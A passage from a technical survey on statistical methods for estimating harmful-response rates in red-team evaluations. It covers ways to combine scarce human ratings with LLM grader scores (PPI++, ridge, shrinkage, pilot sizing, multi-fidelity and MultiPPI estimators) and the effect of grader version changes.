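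One of those experiments is close to red-teaming. Eyre and Madras estimated how often language models refuse a request, using more than 50,000 prompts and answers that people had labeled as refusals or not. They combined small samples of these labels with 1,000 machine-scored answers, repeated this 350 times for each sample size, and measured the average absolute error.

Over the whole dataset, ridge beat PPI++ at every small sample size. For one model, PPI++ had errors up to 20% larger than those from human labels alone, while ridge had errors 10% smaller. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped, those figures correspond to variance ratios of about 1.44 and 0.81. For a second model, whose grader scores had twice the variance of the first's, both methods cut the error by about 30%. Dividing by a small variance magnifies any error in the covariance, so ridge helps most when the grader rarely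 flags anything. In tests on larger samples, the relative gains were greatest at about 20 labels, and ridge became indistinguishable from PPI++ as the number of labels grew.

Eyre and Madras use the same labels to fit the weight and to compute the estimate, so the estimate has the same small bias as PPI++. If the variance of the grader's scores is known, a fixed ridge constant shrinks the weight and this bias by the same proportion.

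Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage does something similar to the whole covariance matrix, the table that holds the variances of the ratings and their covariances. Its usual form replaces the sample matrix S with

(1 − δ) S + δ v̄ I,

where v̄ is the average of the sample variances and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The method estimates δ from the data, aiming for the smallest expected squared error summed over the entries of the matrix. It pulls covariances toward zero and variances toward their average. In the running example, a δ of 0.2 would lower the correlation from 0.68 to 0.54.

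With one human rating and one grader, Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage is equivalent to ridge regression, because dividing the shrunken covariance by the shrunken variance of F gives the ridge weight with α = δ v̄/(1 − δ). Cross-validation chooses α to predict human ratings well, while Ledoit–Wolf chooses δ to estimate the covariance matrix accurately.

Cowen-Breen and colleagues report that Ledoit–Wolf worked best among the covariance estimates in their language-model evaluations, most of which used 250 labelled items. They connect this to a theorem that bounds the loss of precision by a multiple of the error in the estimated covariance matrix. The theorem applies only when that error is below half the matrix's smallest eigenvalue, a measure of how close the ratings are to being redundant. In the running example, the typical error of the ordinary sample matrix falls below this limit only at about 850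 paired items. The theorem is therefore of little use for small pilots, where shrinkage would help most. Their evaluations also used several graders at once, which requires estimating many more covariances than a single weight does.

### Shrinking the estimates themselves

All the methods so far leave the final estimate centred on the human ratings, apart from the small bias of reusing the same labels. Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, give that up. They consider an evaluator who needs many averages at once, such as the harmful-response rate in each of many categories, and they shrink each PPI++ estimate toward the grader's own average for that category. The estimate for category j is

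ω_j × (PPI++ estimate) + (1 − ω_j) × (grader's average), with ω_j = ω/(ω + σ̃_j²),

where σ̃_j² is the variance of the PPI++ estimate. Categories with noisier estimates move further toward the grader. A single number ω, shared by all categories, sets how much to trust the grader overall.

The method chooses ω by estimating the total squared error for each possible value and taking the lowest. Category j contributes

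(2ω_j − 1) σ̃_j² + 2(1 − ω_j) γ̃_j + (1 − ω_j)² (PPI++ estimate − grader's average)²,

where γ̃_j is the covariance between the two averages. The last term does most of the work. If the grader's averages are often far from the PPI++ estimates, the squared gaps are large and the method shrinks less. A single category would give only one gap, too little to judge by, but many categories together show how biased the grader usually is. The idea goes back to the James–Stein estimator of 1961, which has a lower total squared error than separate averages when there are enough of them.

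Li and Ignatiadis tested the method on the average ratings of 200 Amazon food products and on the share of spiral galaxies in 122 groups. They treated 20% of the labels as known, hid the rest, and averaged the squared error over 200 random splits.

| Mean squared error (thousandths) | Labels alone | Grader's average alone | PPI++ | Adaptive shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, general model as grader | 24.3 | 41.3 | 10.6 | 8.5 |
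| Amazon reviews, fine-tuned grader | 24.3 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| Galaxies | 2.07 | 7.20 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

The total error was 13% to 48% lower than with PPI++, and the largest improvement came with the fine-tuned grader, whose averages were already close to the truth. Not every estimate improved. For the galaxies, both methods were more accurate than the labels alone in about two thirds of the groups.

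The bias can be serious when the evaluator averages the categories. Suppose the running example's budget covers ten equal categories with 30 units each, and the grader overstates the rate by 2.5 points in all of them. Each PPI++ estimate has a standard error of about 4.1 points. The best ω_j is 0.27, and shrinkage cuts the typical error within a category to 2.1 points. But the grader's bias has the same sign in every category, so the average over the ten is about 1.8 points too high. Without shrinkage, that average would be unbiased, with a standard error of 1.3 points.

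The method is therefore better suited to estimating individual categories than to reporting an overall rate, which the evaluator should calculate from the unshrunk estimates. Shrinking the estimates can also make inference about any single one invalid, as Emmenegger and colleagues point out, and Li and Ignatiadis leave the construction of suitable intervals to future work. Shrinking the number of human ratings assigned to each category toward a common quota would not introduce the bias that comes from shrinking the estimates, because it changes only how precisely the evaluator measures each category.

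## How large should the pilot be, and can its ratings be reused?

Pilot ratings cost as much as any others. If the evaluator uses m of them to fit the weight and then discards them, only 300 − m units remain for the estimate. In the running example, the best weight gives a variance ratio of 0.57. A discarded pilot of more than 129 ratings would therefore cancel the whole gain, even if it gave the exact best weight.

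A pilot that is too small wastes money by giving a poor weight. The table shows both losses for the running example, with free grading. The evaluator sets the weight to the share of flagged pilot items that people call harmful minus the same share for unflagged items, and ignores the grader if the pilot contains no flagged items. With the best weight and the full budget, the variance ratio would be 0.54.

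| Discarded pilot ratings | Added by the imprecise weight | Added by the smaller main sample | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.84 |
| 150 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 1.11 |

If the pilot's ratings will be discarded, the best pilot size is about 40 ratings, though anything from 30 to 50 does nearly as well. The best size grows roughly with the square root of the budget, so quadrupling the budget would about double it. Even at the best size, a design that discards the pilot loses more than a third of the variance reduction that the grader offers.

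### Rules for when to stop

An evaluator can't work out this table in advance, because it depends on the correlation that the pilot is supposed to measure. Engineers have therefore developed rules for deciding during the pilot whether to continue.

*A bandit-learning approach to multifidelity approximation* (Xu, Keshavarzzadeh and colleagues, 2021) presents a method called adaptive explore-then-commit. It is modeled on a gambler who tries every slot machine to learn about its unknown payouts, then commits to the one that looks best. Each exploration step runs the accurate model and all the low-fidelity ones on the same input. A regression on the results predicts the accurate model's output from the low-fidelity outputs. The method then uses the rest of the budget to run only low-fidelity models, and the regression converts their average output into an estimate of the accurate model's average.

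Dixon, Gorodetsky and colleagues (2025), in *Optimally balancing exploration and exploitation to automate multi-fidelity statistical estimation*, give a general form of the error that the method minimises. With one grader and a total budget B, it becomes

σ_Y² (1 − ρ²)/m + c_G ρ² σ_Y² / (B − (c_H + c_G) m),

where m is the number of items rated during exploration. The first term comes from the variation in human ratings that the grader doesn't explain, and it falls as m grows. The second comes from the grader's average, which gets noisier as exploration leaves less money for grader calls. The sum is smallest at

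m = B / (c + √(c c_G ρ²/(1 − ρ²))), with c = c_H + c_G.

For the running example, this gives 291 human ratings, the same number as the allocation formula. The pilot is then the entire human sample. The regression uses every exploration rating, so the only reason to stop exploring is to save money for grader calls, which are almost free here.

The algorithm of Dixon and colleagues starts with a few items and estimates the best m. If the estimate is more than twice the number of items collected so far, the algorithm doubles the sample. If the estimate is larger than the sample but less than twice its size, the algorithm collects half of the remaining items. Otherwise it stops. Xu and colleagues proved that, as the budget grows, the error of their original method approaches that of the best regression with ideal exploration. Users need to know only the resources each model takes to run and which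 model to trust. Dixon and colleagues improved the second stage by running some low-fidelity models more often than others, and proved that the ratio of the chosen m to the ideal m approaches 1.

These guarantees hold for large budgets, but with a small red-team sample the rule can stop too early. If the sample so far includes at least one harmful response and the grader and the rater have agreed on every item, the estimated unexplained variation is zero, so the formula gives a best m of zero. In the running example, this happens in about 30% of 10-item pilots. The method collects no human ratings after it commits, so stopping there would leave an estimate based on 10 ratings, with a standard error of about 7 points, compared with 1.3 points at the best allocation. Dixon and colleagues add a small term to the estimated variation to encourage early exploration, but the term shrinks as the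 sample grows.

Both papers also assume that the unexplained variance is the same at every value of the low-fidelity models' output, but in the running example it is 0.23 for flagged responses and 0.022 for unflagged ones.

*Bayesian Covariance Uncertainty for Adaptive Pilot-Sampling Termination in Multi-fidelity Uncertainty Quantification* (Coons, Jivani and Huan, 2025) gives a rule, designed for small samples, for when to stop the pilot. The final estimate uses only the budget left after the pilot. The user starts with a prior distribution for the variances and correlations and updates it after each batch of pilot samples. The rule compares the variance of the estimate the user could make now with the variance of an ideal estimate that uses the true correlations and the whole budget. The gap has two parts, an "accuracy loss" from poor settings and a "cost loss" from the budget already spent,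 which correspond to the two middle columns of the table above. The rule averages the gap over the updated distribution, then projects it one or more batches ahead, assuming new data will resemble the old. It stops the pilot when every projected gap is larger than the current one.

Coons and colleagues tested the rule with budgets worth 200 pilot samples. On a benchmark built from powers of a random number, the rule stopped after 13.5 samples on average with one type of prior and cut the variance by a factor of about 21. With two versions of another prior, it stopped after about 61 samples and cut the variance by a factor of about 17. The ideal estimate would cut it by a factor of 27. Stopping early gave better results on average, but they varied much more between runs. On a simulation of fluid flowing through porous material, the rule stopped after 10 to 13 samples and cut the variance by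 a factor of 4.1 to 5.0, out of a possible 6.5.

These pilots are small partly because the low-fidelity models' outputs were strongly correlated with those of the high-fidelity models. The rule also relies on Gaussian approximations, which are a poor fit for yes-or-no ratings of rare harms. An evaluator could instead count the four possible pairs of grader and human verdicts, starting the counts with imaginary items as in the earlier shrinkage example.

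### Discarding, reusing or cross-fitting

Discarding the pilot keeps the weight independent of the ratings it corrects. Coons, Jivani and Huan (2026), in *Active Pilot Sampling for Multi-Fidelity Estimation in Stochastic Optimization*, state this independence as a condition for an unbiased estimate and criticise methods that break it by reusing pilot samples.

However, the bias from fitting a weight to the same ratings is small and shrinks as the sample grows. Discarding the pilot ratings adds more error. In the running example with free grading, discarding a pilot of 40 gives a variance ratio of 0.70, while using all 300 ratings both to fit the weight and to compute the estimate gives 0.54.

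Cross-fitting splits the sample into parts and corrects each part with a weight fitted to the others. This uses all the ratings and keeps each weight independent of the ratings it corrects. With two halves of 150 ratings, the variance ratio is 0.55. With five parts, each weight is fitted to 240 ratings instead of 150, so it varies less. A pilot can also be one of the parts. The evaluator uses the pilot to fit the weight for the later ratings and the later ratings to fit the weight for the pilot, then combines the two estimates in proportion to their sample sizes. Cross-fitting requires a higher correlation, but this is not a problem with 300 ratings.

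For a yes-or-no grader, averaging flagged and unflagged items separately makes cross-fitting unnecessary.

All of this assumes that the evaluator fixes the number of human ratings in advance and chooses the items at random. The pilot and the later ratings then form one random sample, and it doesn't matter which came first.

### When the pilot decides how many more ratings to buy

Reuse causes a more serious bias if the pilot's results determine how many ratings follow. Suppose the evaluator in the running example samples flagged and unflagged responses separately, and 2.3% of the unflagged responses are harmful. The evaluator first collects 20 ratings of unflagged responses. If none of the 20 is harmful, the group looks uniform and the evaluator collects only 20 more ratings; otherwise, the evaluator collects 180 more. In either case, the evaluator then averages all the ratings in the group.

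The pilot contains no harmful response 63% of the time. Its 20 zeros then make up half of the final sample, so the expected average is only 1.1%. The other 37% of the time, the pilot contains 1.23 harmful responses on average. Adding the 180 later ratings gives an expected average of 2.7%. Over many repetitions the estimate therefore averages

0.63 × 1.1% + 0.37 × 2.7% ≈ 1.7%,

when the true value is 2.3%. A quarter of the harm in the group has disappeared. Unflagged responses make up 87.5% of the set, so the overall harmful-response rate comes out about half a point too low.

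Each batch is unbiased by itself, but their average is biased because a pilot with no harmful responses gets half the weight, while a pilot with some gets only a tenth. Cross-fitting can't remove this bias because it is unrelated to λ. The same bias arises when an evaluator uses a pilot to choose the size of the whole study. A pilot with few harmful responses suggests a low variance, which leads to a small study in which the pilot gets a large weight.

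In 40% of repetitions, the group ends up with 40 ratings and no harmful responses. The usual variance formula then gives an estimated variance of zero for the group, so the estimates furthest below the truth look the most precise.

The evaluator can avoid the bias by using only the later ratings for the group, since their average has an expected value of 2.3% whatever the pilot contained. Alternatively, the evaluator can fix the pilot's share of the final average before seeing any ratings.

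### Pilots of a fifth of the budget

Liu and colleagues tested several of these choices on the preference data and the 19 question-answering systems described earlier. For each system, they sorted 1,000 answers into ten groups by grader score and allowed 250 human ratings. The pilot used 50 of these ratings, five per group.

They compared three ways of setting quotas, the number of remaining ratings each group gets. Proportional quotas follow group size. Score-only quotas give more ratings to groups where the grader's scores predict more variation. Learned quotas give more ratings to groups where the gap between human rating and grader score varied most in the pilot.

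They also compared three ways of combining the pilot ratings with later ones. In a group of M items, the m pilot ratings average ȳ_A and the t later ratings average ȳ_T.

- Completion counts the pilot items as they are and uses the later ratings to stand for all the remaining items: [m ȳ_A + (M − m) ȳ_T]/M. It is unbiased even when the pilot sets the quotas.
- Composite averages the pilot mean and the Completion estimate, with shares fixed before anyone sees the ratings. It is also unbiased.
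- Pooling averages all m + t ratings equally. It is biased if the pilot affects t, as in the example above.

With proportional quotas, the pilot does not influence the later sample. Composite and Pooling then give exactly the same estimate as a single round of 250 ratings, while Completion has about 19% more error. In a much larger set, Completion would nearly discard the pilot, and its extra error would approach 25%.

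Learned quotas did badly with the unbiased methods. They beat a single proportional round on none of the 19 systems with Completion, one with Composite and 14 with Pooling. But Pooling did better with score-only quotas than with learned ones on every system. Using the pilot's results to set quotas therefore produced worse estimates than ignoring them, probably because five ratings give little information about the variation within a group.

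Averaging the learned and score-only quotas worked much better. The table uses Pooling throughout.

| Quotas for the later ratings | Systems with lower error than score-only | Median error relative to score-only | Coverage of nominal 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-only | – | 1.00 | 93.8–95.1% |
| Learned | 0 of 19 | 1.10 | 75.2–91.2% |
| Average of learned and proportional | 8 of 19 | 1.02 | 92.2–94.0% |
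| Average of learned and score-only | 17 of 19 | 0.93 | 88.1–93.5% |

On the preference data, however, the average of learned and score-only quotas beat score-only quotas in only one of eight configurations. In one of the others, every simulated pilot contained a group with no variation. Liu and colleagues had programmed the learned rule to switch to proportional quotas in that case, so the pilot never influenced the quotas. Pilots for rare harms would often have this problem because most groups of unflagged responses would contain only harmless ratings.

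Averaging the quotas also left the intervals too narrow. To find out why intervals fail after a pilot sets the quotas, Liu and colleagues examined the fully learned quotas. With Composite, the estimate and its estimated variance are both correct on average, but the intervals contained the true value only 85.0% to 93.0% of the time. The median variance estimate was only 55% to 75% of the true variance, and occasional very high estimates brought the average up. Using the true variance instead raised coverage to between 94.0% and 95.2%.

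Pooling was also biased, by up to 1.8 percentage points. Correcting the variance alone brought coverage only to between 86.8% and 95.1%, and reaching about 95% on every system required removing the bias too. An evaluator who lets a pilot set the quotas needs to check the ordinary interval before using it, for example by simulating the whole procedure on an earlier evaluation in which people rated everything.

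A method with lower error on most systems is not necessarily better at picking the best one. Score-only quotas with Pooling gave lower errors than a single proportional round on 17 of the 19 systems, but picked the best system slightly less often, in 98.7% of simulations compared with 99.1%.

### Choosing individual items

Active selection goes further than quotas by giving each item its own probability of human rating, usually higher where the grader seems unsure. To keep the estimate unbiased, the evaluator starts with the grader's average score over the whole set and adds a correction for each rated item. The correction is the human rating minus the grader's score, divided by that item's probability of being rated and by the number of items in the whole set.

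Small probabilities make this risky. An item with a 2% chance of human rating counts 50 times if a person rates it. In a set of 2,000 responses, one harmful response that the grader confidently called safe would then raise the estimate by 2.5 percentage points. If the probability is zero, no one checks the item, and any error in its score stays in the estimate. One of the rules that Liu and colleagues tested measures uncertainty by how close the score is to one half, so it gives a probability of zero to scores of exactly 0 or 1. A plain yes-or-no grader produces only those scores, so the rule would give every item a probability of zero.

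Liu and colleagues tested two published methods at 250 ratings per question-answering system. Active statistical inference sets the selection probabilities from the grader's scores. A robust version also uses a pilot to decide how far to move those probabilities back toward equal ones. The robust version beat the same procedure with equal probabilities on 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat proportional sampling from ten score groups on only four. Active statistical inference beat proportional sampling on seven. On the preference data, the robust version never beat proportional sampling.

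Comparing active selection with equal probabilities is misleading because it credits active selection for information that score groups already use. The robust version controls only the expected number of ratings and exceeded 250 in about 48% of runs, but differences in the number of ratings did not explain the result. The counts of four and seven stayed the same after adjustment for the ratings each method actually used. Active selection within the score groups did not help consistently either.

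### When to skip the pilot

A pilot makes most sense when the grader is expensive. If a grader score costs a tenth as much as a human rating, the grader is worth using only if its correlation with human ratings exceeds 0.57, and scoring a set of 2,000 responses would use 200 of the 300 units in the budget. Spending 40 units first to find out whether the correlation is high enough could be worthwhile.

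If the grader has already scored the whole set, there are no grader calls left to allocate, and with a fixed design there is no need to estimate a weight. Liu and colleagues recommend that evaluators without relevant human ratings from earlier work start with proportional sampling from five to ten score groups, or fewer on a small budget. In the running example, which has only flagged and unflagged groups, proportional sampling lets all 300 ratings count toward the estimate, and the variance ratio is 0.54.

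## Do several graders help when the pilot is small?

An evaluator may have a keyword filter or small classifier that costs almost nothing, and a large model that grades better but costs more per call. Suppose the grader in the running example is the large model and costs 0.1 unit per call. Using it alone then gives a variance ratio of 0.90. The filter costs 0.001 unit per call and flags 60% of harmful responses and 10% of harmless ones. Its correlation with the human ratings is 0.42, compared with 0.68 for the model. Assume the two make mistakes independently, which gives a correlation of 0.29 between their verdicts.

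### Nested samples

Multi-fidelity Monte Carlo handles several graders by nesting their samples. People rate n₀ items. The model scores those and others, n₁ in all, and the filter scores all of these and more, n₂ in all. The estimate is

Ȳ(n₀) + λ₁ [F̄₁(n₁) − F̄₁(n₀)] + λ₂ [F̄₂(n₂) − F̄₂(n₁)],

where F₁ is the model and F₂ the filter. The first bracket corrects for chance in the human sample, and the second for chance in the model's sample.

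Each grader keeps the weight it would have on its own, ρ times the ratio of standard deviations, because the two corrections are uncorrelated. This follows from a rule in Dixon, Warner and colleagues (2023), in *Covariance Expressions for Multi-Fidelity Sampling with Multi-Output, Multi-Statistic Estimators*. The covariance between two raters' averages equals their covariance on a single item, times the number of items they share, divided by the product of the two sample sizes. If one sample lies inside the other, that leaves the single-item covariance divided by the larger sample size, and the four terms linking the two brackets cancel. The correlation between the graders drops out, and the variance is

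σ_Y² [(1 − ρ₁²)/n₀ + (ρ₁² − ρ₂²)/n₁ + ρ₂²/n₂].

The best sample size for each rater is proportional to the square root of the ratio of its numerator to its price. In the example, a budget of 300 units buys 240 human ratings, about 555 model calls and 4,350 filter calls, which gives a variance ratio of 0.84. With the filter as the only automated grader, the ratio would be 0.85, so the model is hardly worth running at this price, even though it is the better grader.

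Nesting also cannot improve on the limit for the model alone, because the filter in this scheme only reduces the cost of estimating the model's average. If both graders were free, the last two terms would vanish and leave 1 − ρ₁², which is that limit.

### Joint weights and the correlations they need

Approximate control variates remove the restriction on samples. Each grader gets two samples, which may overlap with the other samples in any way, and the evaluator chooses all the weights together by inverting the covariance matrix of the corrections. Multilevel best linear unbiased estimators instead group the items by which raters score them and combine the group averages by least squares.

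In the example, it is enough to keep the nested samples and fit the two weights jointly on the items that both graders scored. The variance formula then uses R², the share of the variance in the human ratings that the graders explain together, instead of ρ₁². R² is 0.52, compared with 0.46 for the model alone.

| Graders used | Correlations needed | Variance ratio, model at 0.1 unit | Variance ratio, free grading |
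|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Filter | 1 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Both, nested with separate weights | 2 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Both, joint weights | 3 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

The gain depends on the extra correlation, which is between the graders. If it were 0.62 instead of 0.29, the filter would explain no variance in the human ratings beyond what the model already explains. With M raters, including the human, the nested scheme needs M − 1 correlations and the freer schemes need M(M − 1)/2. For four raters, that is 3 correlations compared with 6, and for six raters it is 5 compared with 15.

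### MultiPPI

MultiPPI, the method of Cowen-Breen and colleagues, considers every possible group of raters. For each group I it decides how many items, n_I, those raters should score and what weights their scores should get. The weights on the human ratings must add up to 1 across the groups, and the weights on each grader must add up to 0, so that any constant bias in a grader cancels. At the best weights, the variance of the estimate is the human entry of the matrix

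(Σ_I n_I C_I⁻¹)⁻¹,

where C_I is the covariance matrix of the raters in group I, and its inverse has zeros added for the absent raters. Each scored item adds information equal to the inverse of its group's matrix, and inverting the total gives the variance. With one grader, the result is the formula for two sources used throughout. Standard optimisation software can find the best numbers n_I. Multilevel best linear unbiased estimators rest on the same formula, so evidence about how they behave bears on MultiPPI too.

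Cowen-Breen and colleagues proved that if the covariances are known, no other estimator on the same budget has a lower worst-case error over all distributions with those covariances. This includes estimators that are biased or nonlinear in the scores. A nonlinear method, such as one that converts scores with a curve, can still do better on a particular distribution.

When the covariances come from data, the theorem mentioned earlier limits the extra squared error to

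(4σ²/γ) × (error in the covariance matrix),

where σ² is the variance of the estimate from human ratings alone and γ is the smallest eigenvalue of the true matrix. At the largest matrix error that the theorem allows, γ/2, the permitted loss is twice the variance of human ratings alone. For the running example with one free grader, the bound promises an improvement over human ratings only with about 16,000 paired items. Actual performance is far better than that, but the bound does identify a real danger, because adding a grader that nearly duplicates another makes γ small.

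### Results with 250 labelled items

Cowen-Breen and colleagues tested MultiPPI on three tasks, each with 250 items that had labels and scores from every grader. They had a separate budget for scoring more items, worth up to 2,000 calls to the most expensive grader. They compared MultiPPI with estimates from the labels alone, with PPI++ using each grader separately, and with a version of PPI++ that runs every grader on every item and fits a weight for each grader.

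On Chatbot Arena, they estimated how often people preferred Claude 2.1 to a version of GPT-4, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash as graders. PPI++ with Pro alone was not the best choice at any budget, because Pro cost more than Flash and its verdicts correlated no better with human votes. But among the methods compared with MultiPPI, Flash alone did best on small budgets and the two graders together did best on large ones. Pro's verdicts therefore contained information that Flash's lacked, which could not be seen from Pro's correlation with the votes alone.

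The ProcessBench task was to estimate the share of mathematical solutions without an error. The four graders were one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, stopped after 125, 250, 375 or 500 words of reasoning. A longer run also yields the shorter runs' verdicts with little extra computation, so the computation needed for a group of graders depends mainly on its longest run. More reasoning raised the correlation with the labels but did not reduce the bias, which any of these estimators removes anyway. MultiPPI relied on the 125-word grader when the budget was small. As the budget grew, it switched to a cascade in which graders with shorter reasoning helped estimate the averages of those with longer reasoning.

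The third task was to estimate how often biographies of 524 computer scientists agreed with known facts. The graders were groups of one to three copies of a small model that debated for one or two rounds. The "true" labels were majority votes of five verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so this task measured agreement with a stronger model, not with people.

MultiPPI had the lowest error on all three tasks at every budget. Its 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, except on the biographies with a large grading budget, where they contained it about 94% of the time. This happened because fitting the weights to the same labels used for the estimate adds a small bias. As the number of grader calls increases, the bias grows toward a fixed limit while the reported interval keeps narrowing. PPI++ had the same problem, especially when it used all the graders. The problem disappeared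 when the number of labels grew in proportion to the budget.

### Four models and a handful of pilot items

Stanley and colleagues examined much smaller pilots. They simulated an accurate model and three less accurate ones with Gaussian outputs. Each less accurate model used a tenth as much of the budget per run as the one before it and was less correlated with the accurate model. They set the correlation between the accurate model and the best of the other three to eight values between 0.5 and 0.95, drew 20 pilots of each size, and used each pilot to choose the weights and the allocation. They then calculated each estimator's true variance.

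The flexible estimators had lower variance than the nested one when the pilot was large, but could have far higher variance when it was small. The pilot size at which the ranking changed depended on the problem, but in the tests the nested estimator always had lower variance with more than two models and fewer than 10 pilot items. The multilevel best linear unbiased estimator, the one most closely related to MultiPPI, was the most sensitive to pilot error. A second experiment with randomly generated sets of models showed the same pattern, though the nested estimator did slightly worse there.

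The flexible estimators also understated their variance. With the smallest pilots, the variance calculated from the pilot could be a tenth of the true variance. The nested estimator's calculated variance was much closer to the true value, even with about five pilot items.

Stanley and colleagues suggest two reasons. A flexible estimator uses every correlation in the matrix, so it fits even those that arose by chance. It also has to invert a dense matrix, which magnifies errors, while the nested estimator's matrix is diagonal, so each weight can be calculated separately.

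Two near-duplicate graders illustrate the second problem. Suppose their correlations with human ratings are 0.68 and 0.66, and their correlation with each other is 0.95. On a standardised scale, the best joint weights are 0.54 and 0.14. If the pilot estimates the correlations with human ratings as 0.72 and 0.62 instead, the weights become 1.34 and −0.66. The evaluator then expects the graders to explain 56% of the variance, but with these weights they explain only 40%, less than the 46% that the better grader would explain alone. With 10 Gaussian pilot items, an error of this size in the weights is less than one standard error.

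The average damage is easy to calculate for Gaussian ratings and free grading. Fitting K weights jointly to m pilot items multiplies the unexplained variance, 1 − R², by

(m − 2)/(m − K − 2).

The graders therefore improve on human ratings alone only if R² exceeds K/(m − 2). For one grader, this is the threshold given earlier for a fitted weight. The unexplained variance measured in the pilot averages only (m − K − 1)/(m − 1) times its true value, because the weights are partly fitted to noise.

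| Pilot items | R² needed, one grader | R² needed, three graders | Variance multiplied by, three graders | True variance relative to the pilot's prediction, three graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25% | 75% | 4.0 | 10 times |
| 10 | 13% | 38% | 1.6 | 2.4 times |
| 50 | 2% | 6% | 1.07 | 1.1 times |
| 250 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 1.01 | 1.02 times |

Even without any mistake in the allocation, six pilot items and three graders are enough to produce a tenfold understatement.

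### Do the two sets of results conflict?

Cowen-Breen and colleagues also ran their tests with only 10 labels, and MultiPPI still had the lowest error on every task. This does not necessarily contradict the simulations, because their comparison did not include a nested estimator that fits each grader's weight separately. MultiPPI and the other method that used several graders both fit their weights jointly.

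A bad covariance estimate could also do less harm in the MultiPPI experiments, because the number of labels was fixed and only grader calls could be wasted. In the simulations, the pilot determined how the entire budget was divided, so an inflated correlation could leave the accurate model with very few runs. MultiPPI also used Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which pulls the graders' estimated covariances toward zero. In a separate test with 50 labels, this gave better results than the ordinary covariance matrix at every budget. Stanley and colleagues used the ordinary matrix and tested their minimax adjustment with only two models, so nobody has compared flexible and nested estimators on small pilots with shrinkage applied to both.

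The two papers agree about intervals. In the MultiPPI tests with 10 labels, every method's 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

### Choosing graders item by item

MultiPPI fixes how many items each group of raters scores but picks the items at random. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) choose which graders to run on each item and how likely a person is to label it. A separate model uses easily computed features, such as document length, to predict how large the graders' error will be. Items with larger predicted errors are more likely to get a human label, and the usual reweighting keeps the estimate unbiased.

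The method was tested on simulated data, AI-written hospital summaries, personal incomes and bank marketing, in 47 combinations of dataset, price and budget. Its intervals were on average about 20% narrower than those from labels alone, compared with about 15% for the best version with a single grader. Those figures correspond to variance reductions of roughly 36% and 28%, so a single grader gave most of the benefit. In one set of tests, mixing graders narrowed the intervals by 7.5% on the income data but by only 1.7% on the marketing data, where the method used the cheap grader alone for at least 90% of the items.

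These figures leave out the labels used to train the error predictions. Brawand and colleagues used 2,400 labelled records for this on the income data. The tests behind the 7.5% figure had budgets of 72 to 492 units, at 1 unit per label. They note that a single grader may give narrower intervals when there is little calibration data. The method therefore suits a developer who repeats an evaluation and already has many ratings from earlier rounds, but is poorly suited to a first evaluation with 300 units.

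By contrast, *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves that, when the goal is an accurate score for every item, the best plan gives each item to a single judge, the one with the lowest product of price and variance. The proof assumes that every judge's scores are independent and centred on the same true score. Under that assumption, a second judge helps only by averaging out noise, and more calls to the best-value judge do that for the same price or less.

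Lee and colleagues call the assumption of a shared true score an idealisation that may hold approximately after calibration. Red-team graders don't satisfy it without calibration, and calling the running example's grader repeatedly would only give a more precise estimate of its biased rate of 12.5%. The result can help reduce the random variation in a grader's scores, but an evaluator can't use it to decide how many graders to combine with human raters.

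### Pilots of 10, 50 and 250

With 10 pilot items, it is safer to use one grader or a nested scheme whose correlations come mostly from earlier evaluations. Yes-or-no ratings make joint weights even less practical than the Gaussian table suggests. To calculate both weights in the example, the pilot must include at least three of the four possible pairs of verdicts from the model and the filter. About 45% of 10-item pilots include fewer than three, and the matrix then has no inverse.

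At 50 items, combining two graders with clearly different kinds of errors can be worthwhile if the evaluator shrinks the covariances. If grading is free, the variance ratio under a large-sample approximation is about 0.55 with both the model and the filter, and 0.58 with the model alone. The 50 items would include only about five harmful responses, so this small difference could easily vanish in practice. Adding a near-duplicate of the model would be a mistake because it adds almost no new information and makes the weights unstable.

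At 250 items the same approximation gives 0.49 with both graders and 0.55 with one, and fitting a few more weights adds little error. Price then matters more than pilot error in deciding which graders to run. A pilot of 250 is possible on a budget of 300 units because the procedure of Cowen-Breen and colleagues does not need a separate pilot. The evaluator fixes the number of human ratings, collects them on random items, runs every grader on those items, and only then decides which graders should score the rest.

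## What changes when the grader or the tested model gets a new version?

The calculations so far apply to one version of the grader and one version of the tested model, but developers often replace both. A new grader gives different scores to the same responses. A new tested model writes different responses, which the same grader may score more or less accurately. Each human rating applies to a particular response, so existing ratings stay valid when the grader changes, but they don't cover a new model's responses.

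### A new grader

A grader's version includes its instructions as well as its weights. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had one Claude model judge six models' responses to 400 harmful requests, using 12 differently worded grading prompts with the same definition of harm. The harmful-response rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the grading prompt, while GPT-4.1's stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%. Zhang had no human ratings, so the results don't show which prompt is best.

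Replacing the grading model can have an equally uneven effect. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) compared GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Sonnet 5 as graders of 3,534 answers to clinical questions. GPT-5.4-nano rated more answers unsafe than Sonnet 5 did, by 54 percentage points for answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash but only 5 points for those from Grok 4.3. The measured benefit of a safety prompt also depended on the grader, at 24.7 points with GPT-5.4-nano and 13.1 with Sonnet 5. An evaluator therefore can't adjust for a grader upgrade by subtracting the same constant from every model's rate.

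Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied upgrades in more detail, though with graders of research proposals, not safety graders. They had the old and new versions of three open-weight models score 348 proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions. A fixed set of 48 of these proposals, including 12 clean and 12 flawed ones, served as anchors for comparing versions. Zhang and Yang later had two pairs of commercial models score the anchors.

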